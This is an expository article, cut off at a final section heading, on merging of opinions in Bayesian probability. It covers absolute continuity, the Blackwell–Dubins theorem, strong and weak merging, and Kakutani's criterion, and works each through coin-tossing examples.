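# Merging of opinions, absolute continuity and the limits of Solomonoff convergence

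## Forecasters, priors and true processes

Merging of opinions is a topic in probability theory that concerns when an observer's forecasts come to agree with the true probabilities. The observer watches a sequence of data unfold, assigns a probability to everything it might still do, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. Under some conditions the forecasts never agree with the true probabilities, however long the sequence runs. The theorems do not assume that observations are independent or that the process repeats itself, so they apply to an opponent's moves in a long game as well as to coin tosses. They do assume some relation between the observer's starting probabilities and the process that generates the data, and the main question is how strong that relation has to be.

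### Sequences, strings and measures

Suppose each observation is a 0 or a 1. This assumption loses little generality because anything a computer can store can be encoded as a sequence of bits, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that collects the scattered results on merging. A finite string such as 0110 records the observations so far. An infinite sequence is the complete record that would exist if the observations never stopped.

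To specify a probability measure μ on infinite binary sequences, it is enough to state, for each finite string x, the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string must have probability 1, and μ(x) must equal μ(x0) + μ(x1), where x0 and x1 are x followed by 0 and by 1. These probabilities determine the probability of every other event in the theory. A fair coin gives each string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ. A coin of bias 2/3, which comes up 1 with probability 2/3 independently on each toss, gives the string 110 the probability 2/3 · 2/3 · 1/3 = 4/27.

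Two measures appear throughout the subject. The true process, μ, is the measure that generates the observations. The prior, ξ, belongs to the forecaster, and its forecasts are conditional probabilities: after the string x, the forecast that the next symbol will be 1 is

ξ(1 | x) = ξ(x1) / ξ(x).

The formula divides by zero if ξ(x) = 0, so a forecaster should give positive probability to every finite string that might occur.

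A measure on binary sequences can be drawn as a tree in which every finite string is a node with two branches, one for 0 and one for 1, and each branch has a probability. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, use this picture to make Bayesian learning less mysterious. A prior is a complete list of forecasts, one for every history that could occur, and Bayes' rule translates between these forecasts and the probabilities of whole strings. If the branch probabilities of two trees are filled in separately at random, there is no reason for the trees to look alike far from the root. For forecasts to converge, the two measures must be related in some way from the start.

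### Events near and far

Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, mention two events to which a measure on coin tosses must assign probabilities: that the first toss lands heads, and that the proportion of heads tends to 1/4. One toss settles whether the first event occurs, but no finite number settles the second, since every finite sequence has continuations in which the proportion tends to 1/4 and others in which it doesn't. Probabilists call the second a tail event because changing any finite initial stretch of the data doesn't affect whether it occurs.

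Some hypotheses fall in between. Leike's example is "all ravens are black", read as a claim about an endless series of observations. One white raven refutes it, but no finite number of observations can prove it.

The distinction matters because a forecaster can do well on near events and badly on far ones. A forecaster who is certain that a fair coin lands on one with probability 0.5001 is off by only 0.0001 in each forecast of the next toss. Yet this forecaster gives probability 1 to the proportion of ones tending to 0.5001, an event whose true probability is zero. Miller and Sanchirico use two such coins, with biases 1/2 and 1/2 + ε, to show that two measures can give probability 1 to disjoint events while differing only slightly at each toss.

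### A mixture of two coins

Most of the priors in this literature are Bayesian mixtures. The forecaster lists countably many candidate processes, gives each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted sum:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x).

After the string x, the weight of each candidate ν becomes w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x). A candidate gains weight if it gave x a higher probability than the mixture ξ did, and loses weight if it gave x a lower one.

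Suppose the two candidates are coins of bias 1/3 and 2/3, each with weight 1/2. Before any data, the forecast of a 1 is 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/2. If the first outcome is a 1, its probability was 2/3 under the coin of bias 2/3 and 1/2 under the mixture, so that coin's weight rises to (1/2 · 2/3) / (1/2) = 2/3 and the other coin's weight falls to 1/3. The next forecast of a 1 is 2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 5/9.

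Each further 1 doubles the odds in favour of the coin of bias 2/3, and each 0 halves them. If that coin is the true process, ones outnumber zeros by about a third of the number of tosses, and the odds soon become overwhelming.

| Observations so far | Weight on the coin of bias 2/3 | Forecast that the next symbol is 1 | ξ(x)/μ(x), if that coin is the true process |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
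| 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.750 |
| 11 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.625 |
| 110 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.750 |
| 20 ones and 10 zeros | 0.999 | 0.666 | 0.5005 |

The mixture's forecasts depend on past tosses, so it is not itself a coin of any fixed bias. This dependence is the form learning takes in a prior.

### Comparing the prior with the truth

The last column of the table is the likelihood ratio Y_t = ξ(x_1…x_t) / μ(x_1…x_t), which is the probability the forecaster gave to the first t observations divided by their true probability. In the example it settles towards 1/2, the true coin's starting weight. When μ is one of the candidates in a mixture, its current weight equals its starting weight divided by Y_t. No weight can exceed 1, so Y_t can never fall below the starting weight.

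The ratio also has a useful balance property. From its starting value of 1 it moves to 3/4 if the first symbol is a 1 (true probability 2/3) and to 3/2 if it is a 0 (true probability 1/3), and the average of the two outcomes is 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 3/2 = 1. The same holds at every later step: under μ, the expected next value of Y_t is its present value. Probabilists call such a quantity a martingale, and a martingale that never goes negative converges with probability 1. (Some authors put the truth on top. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture in an online course on quantitative economics, works with the reciprocal, so it pays to check before comparing formulas.)

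Dominance is the strongest of the standard conditions on a prior. The prior ξ dominates μ if, for some constant c > 0, ξ(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for every finite string x. The mixture above dominates each of its two coins with c = 1/2. In general, a Bayesian mixture dominates every candidate in it, with the candidate's weight as the constant.

Absolute continuity is a weaker condition than dominance. The true process μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, written μ ≪ ξ, if every event that ξ gives probability zero also has probability zero under μ. This means the forecaster has not ruled out any event with positive true probability. Dominance implies absolute continuity, so either coin is absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture. The condition fails if the true coin has bias 2/3 and the forecaster is certain that the bias is 1/3. Both measures give every finite string a positive probability,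 so no finite number of observations can prove the forecaster wrong. But the event that ones make up 2/3 of the sequence in the limit has true probability 1, and the forecaster gives it probability 0.

The condition covers every event, including events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. With finitely many outcomes, a prior that spreads its probability evenly excludes nothing. Over infinite binary sequences, the even spread is the fair coin, which gives probability zero to every limiting proportion of heads except 1/2. Miller and Sanchirico remark that a measure that seems open-minded in the finite case is highly opinionated in the infinite one. For every μ, the fair coin does meet the much weaker condition that any finite string with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ. Leike calls this local absolute continuity.

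Absolute continuity can hold without dominance, as a slightly contrived example from Leike shows. The true process μ produces ones with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears, and from then on it is a fair coin. The forecaster uses the fair coin from the start. After t ones in a row, the likelihood ratio of the forecaster to μ is (3/4)ᵗ, which eventually falls below any positive constant, so dominance fails. But under μ a 0 appears with probability 1. After that the two measures make identical forecasts and the ratio stays at some positive value, so absolute continuity holds. The difference arises because dominance requires a single positive lower bound on the ratio for every string, including prefixes of the endless run of ones, while absolute continuity is unaffected by a set of sequences that has probability zero under μ.

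The total variation distance between two measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a single toss of the coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3, it is 1/3. For three tosses it is 13/27, or about 0.48, attained by the event "at least two ones". Over the whole infinite sequence it is 1, because the limiting proportion of ones is, with probability 1, 1/3 for one coin and 2/3 for the other. So a statement that two forecasts are close in total variation means little unless it specifies how far ahead the events may reach.

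Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected value under μ of the logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x). If the true coin has bias 2/3 and the forecaster is certain of 1/3, it grows by 1/3 of a bit with each toss, without limit. For the mixture it never exceeds one bit, because μ(x)/ξ(x) is never more than 2. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the relative entropy, computed with natural logarithms. For one toss of the two coins, the bound is 0.340, close to the actual distance of 0.333.

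The true process is a computable measure if some program, given any finite string and any requested precision, outputs the string's probability to that precision. A coin with bias 2/3 is computable, but coins with most other biases are not, because there are uncountably many possible biases and only countably many programs.

### Two people, or one person and the truth

Every theorem about merging has two readings. In the truth reading, μ is the process that generates the data, ξ is a forecaster's prior, and the theorem gives conditions under which the forecaster comes to know the process. In the consensus reading, μ and ξ are the priors of two people, Ann and Bob, who watch the same sequence and can come to agree without either being right. The mathematics is the same, but μ ≪ ξ now means that Ann assigns probability 0 to every event to which Bob assigns probability 0, and a conclusion that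 holds "with μ-probability 1" is one Ann is certain of. Bob need not share her certainty unless ξ ≪ μ also holds.

Philosophers have mostly wanted the consensus reading. Stewart and Nielsen describe how it is used to answer the complaint that Bayesian probabilities are merely subjective. The answer is that if people with different priors end up in agreement, the subjectivity of their starting points is temporary. Someone judging whether a given prior will learn a given process needs the truth reading, and the consensus reading alone is not enough.

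A simulation by QuantEcon illustrates this. Two agents watch tosses of a coin whose bias they don't know. Each has a prior spread smoothly over all biases between 0 and 1, but the sceptic initially gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist 8/9. Each gives positive probability to every event that the other does, so absolute continuity holds in both directions. The coin's bias is fixed at 0.65. Over 600 tosses, the total variation distance between the agents' opinions about the entire future falls from 0.99 to 0.23, and both agents' forecasts of the next toss approach 0.65.

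The theorem that absolute continuity suffices for merging does not cover this case, although it looks like a textbook example. A prior spread smoothly over a continuum of biases assigns probability zero to the event that the limiting proportion is exactly 0.65, while the actual coin gives that event probability 1. The two agents' distributions are therefore absolutely continuous with respect to each other, but the coin's is not absolutely continuous with respect to either. The agents' agreement on this path follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a separate result about large samples.

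A third kind of result, which Stewart and Nielsen call convergence to the truth, is easy to confuse with the truth reading. For any event that the whole sequence of data would settle, a Bayesian forecaster gives probability 1 to its own probability for the event tending to 1 if the event is true and to 0 if it is false. That probability 1 is calculated under ξ, so the result also holds for the forecaster who is wrongly certain that a coin has bias 1/3.

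### How the results accumulated

This line of research began in 1962, when David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that absolute continuity is enough for opinions about the whole future to merge. Ray Solomonoff approached prediction through the theory of computation. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed a prior that weights sequences by the lengths of the programs that produce them, and conceded in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. A convergence theorem followed in 1978, using Leonid Levin's proof that the prior dominates every computable measure. Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* gives the resulting bound on the expected total squared error as −½ ln C, where C is the constant of dominance. Game theorists took up the 1962 theorem some thirty years after its publication. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash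 Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) applied it to players who learn to predict one another in an infinitely repeated game, where the "true process" is the play generated by the players' own strategies. A working-paper version required each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning a positive probability on the strategy the opponent has chosen; later writers have also used the phrase for absolute continuity. In a companion paper, *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, Kalai and Lehrer (1992, published in 1994) distinguished agreement about the near future from agreement about the entire future. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996) weakened the requirement further, to near-term forecasts that are accurate at almost all times, and found many cases that meet it without absolute continuity.

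## Three senses in which forecasts can converge to the truth

A forecaster who is certain that a fair coin has bias 0.5001 has learned the coin well enough for some purposes but not for others, depending on which events matter and whether occasional lapses are tolerable. Strong, weak and almost-weak merging differ on these two points, and a prior can satisfy one kind of merging but not another.

### The definitions

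After the first t − 1 observations, let d_k(t) be the total variation distance between the forecaster's probabilities and the true ones for the next k observations. This is the forecaster's largest error in the probability of any event determined by those k observations. For binary observations, d_1(t) is the error in the probability forecast for the next symbol. Let d_∞(t) be the same distance over the entire future, including tail events.

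Strong merging means that, with μ-probability 1,

d_∞(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

From some point on, the forecaster is nearly right about everything at once.

Weak merging means that, with μ-probability 1, for every fixed k,

d_k(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Here the forecaster becomes nearly right about the next observation, the next ten or the next thousand, but may stay wrong about the infinite future.

Almost-weak merging means that, with μ-probability 1, for every fixed k,

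(d_k(1) + d_k(2) + … + d_k(T)) / T → 0 as T → ∞.

Large errors may now recur forever, provided they become rare enough for the average error to tend to zero. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, gives an equivalent condition, that for any positive tolerance, the share of periods in which the error exceeds it tends to zero. The conditions are equivalent because each error lies between 0 and 1. If the average is small, only a small share of errors can be large, and a small share of large errors can raise the average only slightly. Lehrer and Smorodinsky call a set of periods whose share tends to one a "full sequence of times".

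The phrase "with μ-probability 1" allows convergence to fail on a set of sequences with total probability zero under the true process, which could include an endless run of heads from a fair coin. None of the definitions specifies how soon the forecasts must get close to the truth.

Weak merging covers every horizon k, but Leike notes that checking k = 1 is enough. The error over the next k observations, d_k(t), is at most the sum of the errors in the k one-step forecasts, each averaged over the observations that might precede it. If the one-step errors go to zero, so does a sum of k of them. The argument does not extend to the whole future, because the sum then has infinitely many terms. Checking the next symbol is also enough for almost-weak merging.

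Strong merging implies weak merging, because any event about the next k observations is also an event about the whole future. Weak merging implies almost-weak merging, because the average of a sequence that tends to zero also tends to zero.

(Statisticians sometimes use "weak merging" for something else. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026), for example, takes the term from a 1988 paper by D'Aristotile and colleagues, with a different definition.)

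### One fair coin and four forecasters

Neither implication can be reversed, as a single family of examples shows. The true process is a fair coin. The forecaster treats the tosses as independent but gives heads the probability 1/2 + ε_t at toss t, where the sequence ε_t is fixed in advance. The forecaster ignores the data, so d_1(t) is ε_t whatever the earlier tosses were.

| Excess probability for heads, ε_t | Average next-toss error over the first 10,000 tosses | Error about the whole future, from toss 10,000 | Strongest sense that holds |
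|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(4t) | 0.0002 | 0.002 | strong |
| 1/(4√t) | 0.005 | 1 | weak |
| 1/4 at t = 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise 0 | 0.0003 | 1 | almost-weak |
| 1/4 always | 0.25 | 1 | none |

With ε_t = 1/(4t), the forecaster merges strongly. Its error about the whole future goes to zero roughly as 0.2/√t, more slowly than its error about the next toss. At toss 10,000, the error about the whole future is about 0.002, roughly eighty times the next-toss error of 0.000025.

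With ε_t = 1/(4√t), the next-toss error still goes to zero, so there is weak merging, but the distance over the whole future is exactly 1 at every t. This happens because the squared errors, unlike those in the previous case, have an infinite sum. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023) traces this test on the sum to work by Shizuo Kakutani in 1948.

The limiting proportion of heads is 1/2 under both measures, but they disagree completely about the limit of a weighted score. Each head at toss j scores +1/√j, each tail scores −1/√j, and the total for the first n tosses is divided by ln n. For the fair coin, this quantity tends to 0 with probability 1. Under the forecaster's measure, toss j has an average score of 1/(2j), these averages add up to about ½ ln n, and the quantity tends to 1/2. The forecaster is therefore certain of a limit that will not occur. Seeing more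 tosses doesn't change this, because the contribution of any finite number of scores becomes negligible after division by ln n as n grows.

Although this forecaster is artificial, the more sensible agents in QuantEcon's simulation also merge weakly but not strongly with the true coin.

With ε_t = 1/4 at tosses 2, 4, 8 and so on, weak merging fails because the forecaster makes errors of 1/4 infinitely often. But these errors occur at only 13 of the first 10,000 tosses and 20 of the first 1.05 million, so the average error tends to zero. In an example from Leike, the true process is deterministic and every symbol is a 1. The forecaster predicts each 1 with certainty except at increasingly rare times, when it gives a 1 a probability of only 1/2.

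With ε_t = 1/4 always, the average error stays at 1/4 and no sense of merging holds.

The hierarchy classifies forecasters by how their errors behave in the long run, so it doesn't rank them by accuracy at any given date. Over the first 10,000 tosses, the forecaster who errs only at powers of two has a much smaller average error than the one with ε_t = 1/(4√t), but only the second merges weakly.

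### Good guesses without merging

Someone who only has to guess the next symbol may not need merging in any sense. In Leike's example, a coin comes up 1 with probability 1/3, but a forecaster is certain that the probability is 1/4. The best guess is 0 under either probability, so the forecaster makes the same guesses as someone who knows the true probability, and both are wrong a third of the time in the long run. The forecaster's probability for the next symbol is nevertheless off by 1/12 forever.

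That error matters for decisions other than guessing the next symbol. Suppose a ticket costs 0.30 and pays 1 if the next symbol is a 1. It is worth 0.333 on average, but the forecaster values it at 0.25 and turns it down every time. Guessing a binary symbol only requires knowing whether the probability of a 1 is above 1/2, but deciding whether to buy the ticket requires knowing whether it is above 0.30.

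A record of correct guesses is therefore poor evidence of merging. In the fair-coin family it is no evidence at all. Every way of guessing a fair coin is wrong half the time on average, so all four forecasters guess as well as anyone could, including the one who does not merge in any sense.

### Which sense a decision needs

Forecasts affect decisions through expected payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected payoffs under two measures differ by at most the total variation distance between the measures. A forecaster's estimate of a plan's value is therefore off by at most the total variation distance between the forecast and the truth, taken over the part of the future that determines the payoff. Leike uses this bound to match kinds of merging to kinds of agent.

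Weak merging is enough for an agent that cares only about the next few observations. It is also enough for many agents that care about every future period but discount later ones. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the next 44 rewards carry more than 99% of the total weight. Weak merging makes the error over those 44 periods vanish, and later periods can change the estimate by at most 1%. A longer fixed horizon makes this remainder as small as one likes. Noguchi gives the same reason for the turn to weak merging in game theory: players who discount their payoffs don't need information about the infinite future, so strong merging is more than they need to learn to play a Nash equilibrium.

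Discounting alone is not enough. The argument also requires that nearly all the remaining weight lie within a horizon that stays bounded as time passes. If an agent discounts the reward at toss k by 1/k², about half of its remaining weight at toss t lies beyond toss 2t, so its horizon keeps growing.

Weak merging is not always enough for such an agent. Suppose the tosses are divided into blocks that run from one power of two to the next, and every toss in a block pays 1 if heads outnumbered tails in the previous block. The true chance of a majority of heads in a long block is about 1/2. The forecaster with ε_t = 1/(4√t) puts it at about 0.66, even in later blocks, because the growing number of tosses offsets the shrinking bias per toss. At the start of each block, half of the remaining weight falls on rewards that are still uncertain, and the forecaster overvalues each of them by about 0.16.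 Its estimate of the total, on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore about 0.08 too high, and this error does not shrink in later blocks.

Strong merging is enough for any horizon, and an agent whose payoff can depend on the whole future needs it. The same forecaster would pay almost 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the weighted score described above tends to 1/2. The ticket is worthless, but no amount of data would change the forecaster's mind. Even when strong merging is guaranteed, there is limited information about its timing. Vovk observes that the known results about forecasts of the infinite future are all asymptotic, whereas some results about one-step forecasts also bound the errors over a finite stretch of data.

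When an agent's actions affect what it observes, Leike's results concern the value of the course of action the agent is following. The agent may estimate that value perfectly and still be wrong about an alternative it never tries, so merging doesn't imply that it will find the best course of action.

Almost-weak merging can suit an agent judged by its average performance. If the agent's horizon is bounded, the error in its value estimates, averaged over time, tends to zero. An agent that places many small, separate bets loses little from bad forecasts as long as they become rare.

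Rare errors can still dominate the average loss if the stakes on them are large enough. If the earlier forecaster, which gives heads probability 3/4 at tosses 2, 4, 8 and so on, can buy tickets for 0.70 that pay 1 if the toss lands heads, it buys only at those tosses and loses 0.20 per ticket on average. If it buys one ticket each time, its expected loss by toss 1,024 is 2, or about 0.002 per toss. If it instead buys t tickets at toss t, the same forecasts lead to an expected loss of about 409, or 0.40 per toss, and this average does not tend to zero as the game continues. The guarantee for average performance assumes bounded payoffs, and stakes that grow in proportion to time violate that assumption.

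Bounded payoffs do not protect an agent from irreversible mistakes. Suppose an action looks worthwhile when heads has probability 3/4 but not when it has probability 1/2, and tails permanently ends the agent's income. The agent takes this risk only at powers of two, when it wrongly forecasts 3/4, and each time it has an even chance of ruin. Its chance of still having an income after toss 1,024 is 1 in 1,024. After ruin, its forecasts are as accurate as before, and it correctly estimates its future income as zero. The average error in its value estimates can therefore go to zero along with its average income. An agent exposed to such losses needs accurate forecasts at the moments when a great deal depends on them, and almost-weak merging does not guarantee this.

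## Absolute continuity and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Strong merging is the most demanding of the three senses, and the theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962 gives a sufficient condition for it:

If μ ≪ ξ, then with μ-probability 1, d_∞(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

If a forecaster gives positive probability to every event that has positive true probability, their forecasts will almost certainly become nearly right for all future events at once, including tail events.

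The theorem requires μ ≪ ξ, and the converse, ξ ≪ μ, is not enough. Suppose a fair toss first selects one of two coins, with biases 1/3 and 2/3, and the selected coin then produces all the data. If this two-stage process is the truth and the forecaster is certain of bias 2/3, then ξ ≪ μ holds but μ ≪ ξ fails. Half the time the toss selects the coin of bias 1/3, which the prior omits, and the forecaster stays wrong forever. If instead the coin of bias 2/3 is the truth and the two-coin mixture is the prior, then μ ≪ ξ holds and the theorem applies, so including the extra coin does no harm in the long run.

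The theorem also requires that, after each history, the forecaster's conditional probabilities for the future form a probability measure, a property Blackwell and Dubins call "predictive". Stewart and Nielsen explain that this holds automatically when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes. With real-valued observations, a single history usually has probability zero, so the ratio formula for conditional probability is undefined and several versions of the conditional probabilities can fit the same measure. The 1962 theorem guarantees merging for at least one version of the true conditional probabilities, but not for all. Miller and Sanchirico extend the guarantee to every version, provided that a countable collection of events generates all the events at each date, as it does for real-valued observations.

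Both measures must also be countably additive, meaning that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. Some theories of subjective probability, including Leonard Savage's, require this only for finite unions. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) give an example in which the theorem fails under this weaker requirement. The true process keeps producing ones among its zeros, and the prior gives it a weight of 1/2. The other half goes to processes that behave the same way until some date and then produce only zeros. A finitely additive prior can spread that half over the possible dates so that each date gets probability zero. No finite amount of data then lowers the probability of a future switch, so the forecaster keeps giving probability 1/2 to ones appearing infinitely often, although the true probability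 is 1.

### A proof through the density

If μ ≪ ξ, a standard result called the Radon–Nikodym theorem supplies a function Z of the infinite sequence, never negative, such that

μ(A) = E_ξ[Z · 1_A] for every event A.

Here E_ξ is the expected value under the prior, and 1_A equals 1 if A occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The function Z, the density of μ with respect to ξ, is the factor by which one reweights the forecaster's probabilities to get the true ones. For the two-coin mixture with a true bias of 2/3, Z is 2 on sequences where the proportion of ones tends to 2/3, and 0 on sequences where it tends to 1/3.

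No finite number of observations reveals Z, but the forecaster can form an expectation of it. After a string x of length t, that expectation is

Z_t = E_ξ[Z | x] = μ(x) / ξ(x),

which is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio Y_t. After a single 1 in the example, the forecaster's weight on the true coin is 2/3, so Z_1 = 2 · 2/3 = 4/3.

The proof, which QuantEcon works through in full, begins by writing the forecasting error in terms of Z. By Bayes' rule, the true conditional probabilities after x have density Z/Z_t with respect to the forecaster's. The total variation distance is half the expected gap between that density and 1. So the error about the whole future after t observations, which is d_∞(t + 1), equals

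E_ξ[ |Z − Z_t| | x ] / (2 Z_t).

After a single 1 in the example, Z is 2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. The numerator is 8/9 and the denominator is 8/3, so the error is 1/3, which is the weight the forecaster still puts on the wrong coin.

We now show that the denominator converges to a positive limit. The martingale convergence theorem gives Z_t → Z with ξ-probability 1. Since μ ≪ ξ, the convergence also holds with probability 1 under the true process μ. The limit is positive with μ-probability 1 because μ(Z = 0) = E_ξ[Z · 1_{Z = 0}] = 0.

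It remains to show that the numerator goes to zero. This takes some work, because the numerator averages |Z − Z_t| over all the futures that the forecaster still considers possible, and Z may be enormous on a few of them. The remedy is to cut Z at a level M. Let U be the smaller of Z and M, let V = Z − U be the excess, and let U_t and V_t be the forecaster's current expectations of U and V. The numerator is then at most

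E_ξ[ |U − U_t| | x ] + 2 V_t.

For any fixed date m, let W_m be the largest gap between U and U_k at any date k from m onwards. From date m on, the first term is at most the forecaster's expectation of W_m, which converges to W_m because U and U_k are bounded. Since U_k → U, choosing a later m makes W_m arbitrarily small, so the first term converges to zero. The second term converges to 2V, which is zero on any sequence where Z is below M. Since Z is finite, we can choose an M above Z for each sequence, so the numerator converges to zero.

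This argument does not guarantee that the error falls steadily. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes in which the error about the future starts at 0.200 and its expected value under the true process is 0.233 after the first observation. The proof also does not give a date by which the error will be small. Another QuantEcon simulation draws the coin's bias for each of 80 runs from the sceptic's prior, so the sceptic's prior is the true process and the theorem applies to the optimist. The average distance between the two is still 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. The slowest runs have biases below 0.004, to which the optimist's prior gives very little weight.

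### A proof by betting

Miller and Sanchirico prove the theorem by contradiction, using no tool more advanced than a law of large numbers. They suppose that merging fails with positive true probability. Then, for some ε > 0, there is a set of sequences with positive true probability along which the forecaster is infinitely often wrong by more than ε about the probability of some future event. Each such event can be chosen so that a finite number of further observations will settle it.

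Each such occasion allows a bet between the forecaster and an opponent who knows μ. If the forecaster gives the event probability p and its true probability is q, the forecaster receives

(2 − p − q) / (p − q) if the event occurs, and −(p + q) / (p − q) if it doesn't.

Under these terms, the forecaster and the opponent each expect to win 1, the forecaster using the forecast probability p and the opponent using the true probability q. For instance, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the forecaster wins 9 if the event occurs and loses 11 otherwise. The forecaster calculates an expected gain of 0.6 · 9 − 0.4 · 11 = 1, but the true expected gain is 0.5 · 9 − 0.5 · 11 = −1.

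The two parties settle each bet before making the next, so the results are uncorrelated, and no payment exceeds 2/ε. The law of large numbers therefore applies under both measures. Along the sequences where disagreement persists, the opponent wins 1 per bet on average in the long run. But the forecaster is certain that its own average winnings tend to 1 if the bets never stop. The event "the bets never stop and the forecaster loses 1 per bet on average" therefore has positive probability under μ and zero probability under ξ, which contradicts μ ≪ ξ.

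The density proof is shorter, but this one shows more clearly how strong the assumption is. Under absolute continuity, if the forecaster is certain that a statistic will converge to some value, it must converge to that value. These statistics include the average winnings from every betting scheme of this kind. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that assuming absolute continuity comes close to assuming convergence itself, which affects how often one can expect the assumption to hold.

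### The converse

Kalai and Lehrer (1992) proved a converse to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*. If ξ merges strongly with μ, and ξ gives positive probability to every finite string that μ does, then μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ (μ ≪ ξ).

Suppose μ is not absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, so some event A has ξ(A) = 0 but μ(A) = α > 0. Conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero, so the forecaster gives A probability zero after every string that occurs. If the forecasts merged, the true conditional probability of A would also tend to zero with probability 1. Because this probability is bounded, its average over all strings of length t, weighted by their true probabilities, would then tend to zero too. But that average is α for every t, so the forecasts don't merge.

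The proviso about finite strings excludes forecasters who succeed by choosing new forecasts after seeing a string they gave probability zero. Suppose the true process is a fair coin, and the forecaster is certain that the first toss will be a 0 but treats later tosses as fair. If the first toss is a 1, Bayes' rule gives no further forecasts, because it would require dividing by zero. If the forecaster then adopts the fair coin, its forecasts from the second toss on are perfect whatever happens, even though it gave probability zero to an event with probability 1/2. Leike gives a less artificial example, the minimum description length method, which forecasts with the single candidate that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The chosen candidate may rule out a string that later appears, in which case the method switches to another, but it still merges strongly with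 every process on a countable list of candidates.

For a forecaster who never observes a history to which they assigned probability zero, absolute continuity and strong merging are equivalent. Pomatto and colleagues show that without countable additivity, absolute continuity is still necessary for strong merging but no longer sufficient.

### Testing with the likelihood ratio

Checking absolute continuity directly from its definition would require examining every event. Leike states a simpler test: μ ≪ ξ if and only if, with μ-probability 1, the likelihood ratio Y_t does not tend to zero.

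One direction is easy to prove. Under the forecaster's prior, 1/Y_t is a nonnegative martingale, so its limit is finite with probability one. The event Y_t → 0 therefore has prior probability zero, and if its true probability is positive, absolute continuity fails. The test requires knowing μ, so it is useful to an analyst studying a particular process but not to a forecaster who sees only the data.

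For a Bayesian mixture that includes the true process, Y_t never falls below that process's starting weight, and the test is passed at once.

A forecaster certain of bias 1/3 fails the test when the true coin has bias 2/3, even though its prior gives every string of length t a probability of at least 3⁻ᵗ. Each 1 halves the ratio Y_t and each 0 doubles it. After 20 ones and 10 zeros, Y_t is 1/1,024, and in the long run it halves about once every three tosses.

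A prior can also fail while its forecasts of the next toss steadily improve. Suppose the forecaster spreads its prior evenly over all biases between 0 and 1 and the true coin is fair. If heads and tails occur equally often, Y_t is 0.124 after 100 tosses and 0.0125 after 10,000, shrinking roughly as 1.25/√t. Random imbalances between heads and tails are too small to stop Y_t from converging to zero.

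Leike's example of absolute continuity without dominance passes the test. In it, the true process favours ones until the first 0 appears. If n ones precede that 0, the ratio stays at 3/2 · (3/4)ⁿ from then on, which is positive for every n but has no positive lower bound. Leike compares the construction to punching a hole in a measure at a single infinite string, here the endless run of ones, and notes that one could punch countably many such holes without losing absolute continuity.

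### Independent tosses

When the observations are independent under both the true process and the prior, Kakutani's criterion reduces the test to a sum. Let p_t and q_t be the true and forecast probabilities of heads at toss t, all strictly between 0 and 1. The affinity of the two probabilities is

ρ_t = √(p_t q_t) + √((1 − p_t)(1 − q_t)).

ρ_t equals 1 if the forecast is exactly right and is smaller otherwise. If the sum of 1 − ρ_t over all tosses is finite, μ and ξ are absolutely continuous with respect to each other. If the sum is infinite, they are mutually singular, meaning some event has probability 1 under one measure and 0 under the other.

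The affinity ρ_t is the expected value, under the true distribution, of the factor by which toss t multiplies √Y_t. Because the tosses are independent, the expected value of √Y_t is the product ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_t. If the sum is infinite, this product tends to zero, and so Y_t tends to zero with probability 1. If the sum is finite, the product has a positive limit, so the probability that Y_t tends to zero is less than 1. No finite set of tosses affects whether Y_t tends to zero, and for independent tosses such an event has probability either 0 or 1. The probability that Y_t tends to zero is therefore 0, and the prior passes the test.

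For a fair coin and a forecast of 1/2 + ε_t, the affinity ρ_t is ½(√(1 + 2ε_t) + √(1 − 2ε_t)), and 1 − ρ_t is approximately ε_t²/2 when ε_t is small. Strong merging therefore holds exactly when the squared errors have a finite sum. In the previous section's examples of perturbed coins, this sum is about 0.10 for ε_t = 1/(4t), but for ε_t = 1/(4√t) it is about (ln n)/16 over n tosses, which grows without limit. The sum is also infinite when the error is 1/4 at every power of two.

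If the coin's true bias is some other fixed p, then 1 − ρ_t is approximately ε_t²/(8p(1 − p)), so the same rule applies. QuantEcon finds the same pattern for normally distributed observations when the forecaster has the wrong mean. An error proportional to 1/t is small enough, but one proportional to 1/√t is not.

A prior can fail the criterion because of a defect that no realistic amount of data would reveal. With ε_t = 1/(4√t), the expected value of √Y_t is still about 0.63 after a million tosses, and it takes more than 10³¹ tosses to fall to 0.1. The criterion also doesn't apply to any forecaster who learns, since learning makes the forecast depend on earlier tosses. For a prior that learns, one has to study the likelihood ratio itself.

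### No prior merges strongly with every coin

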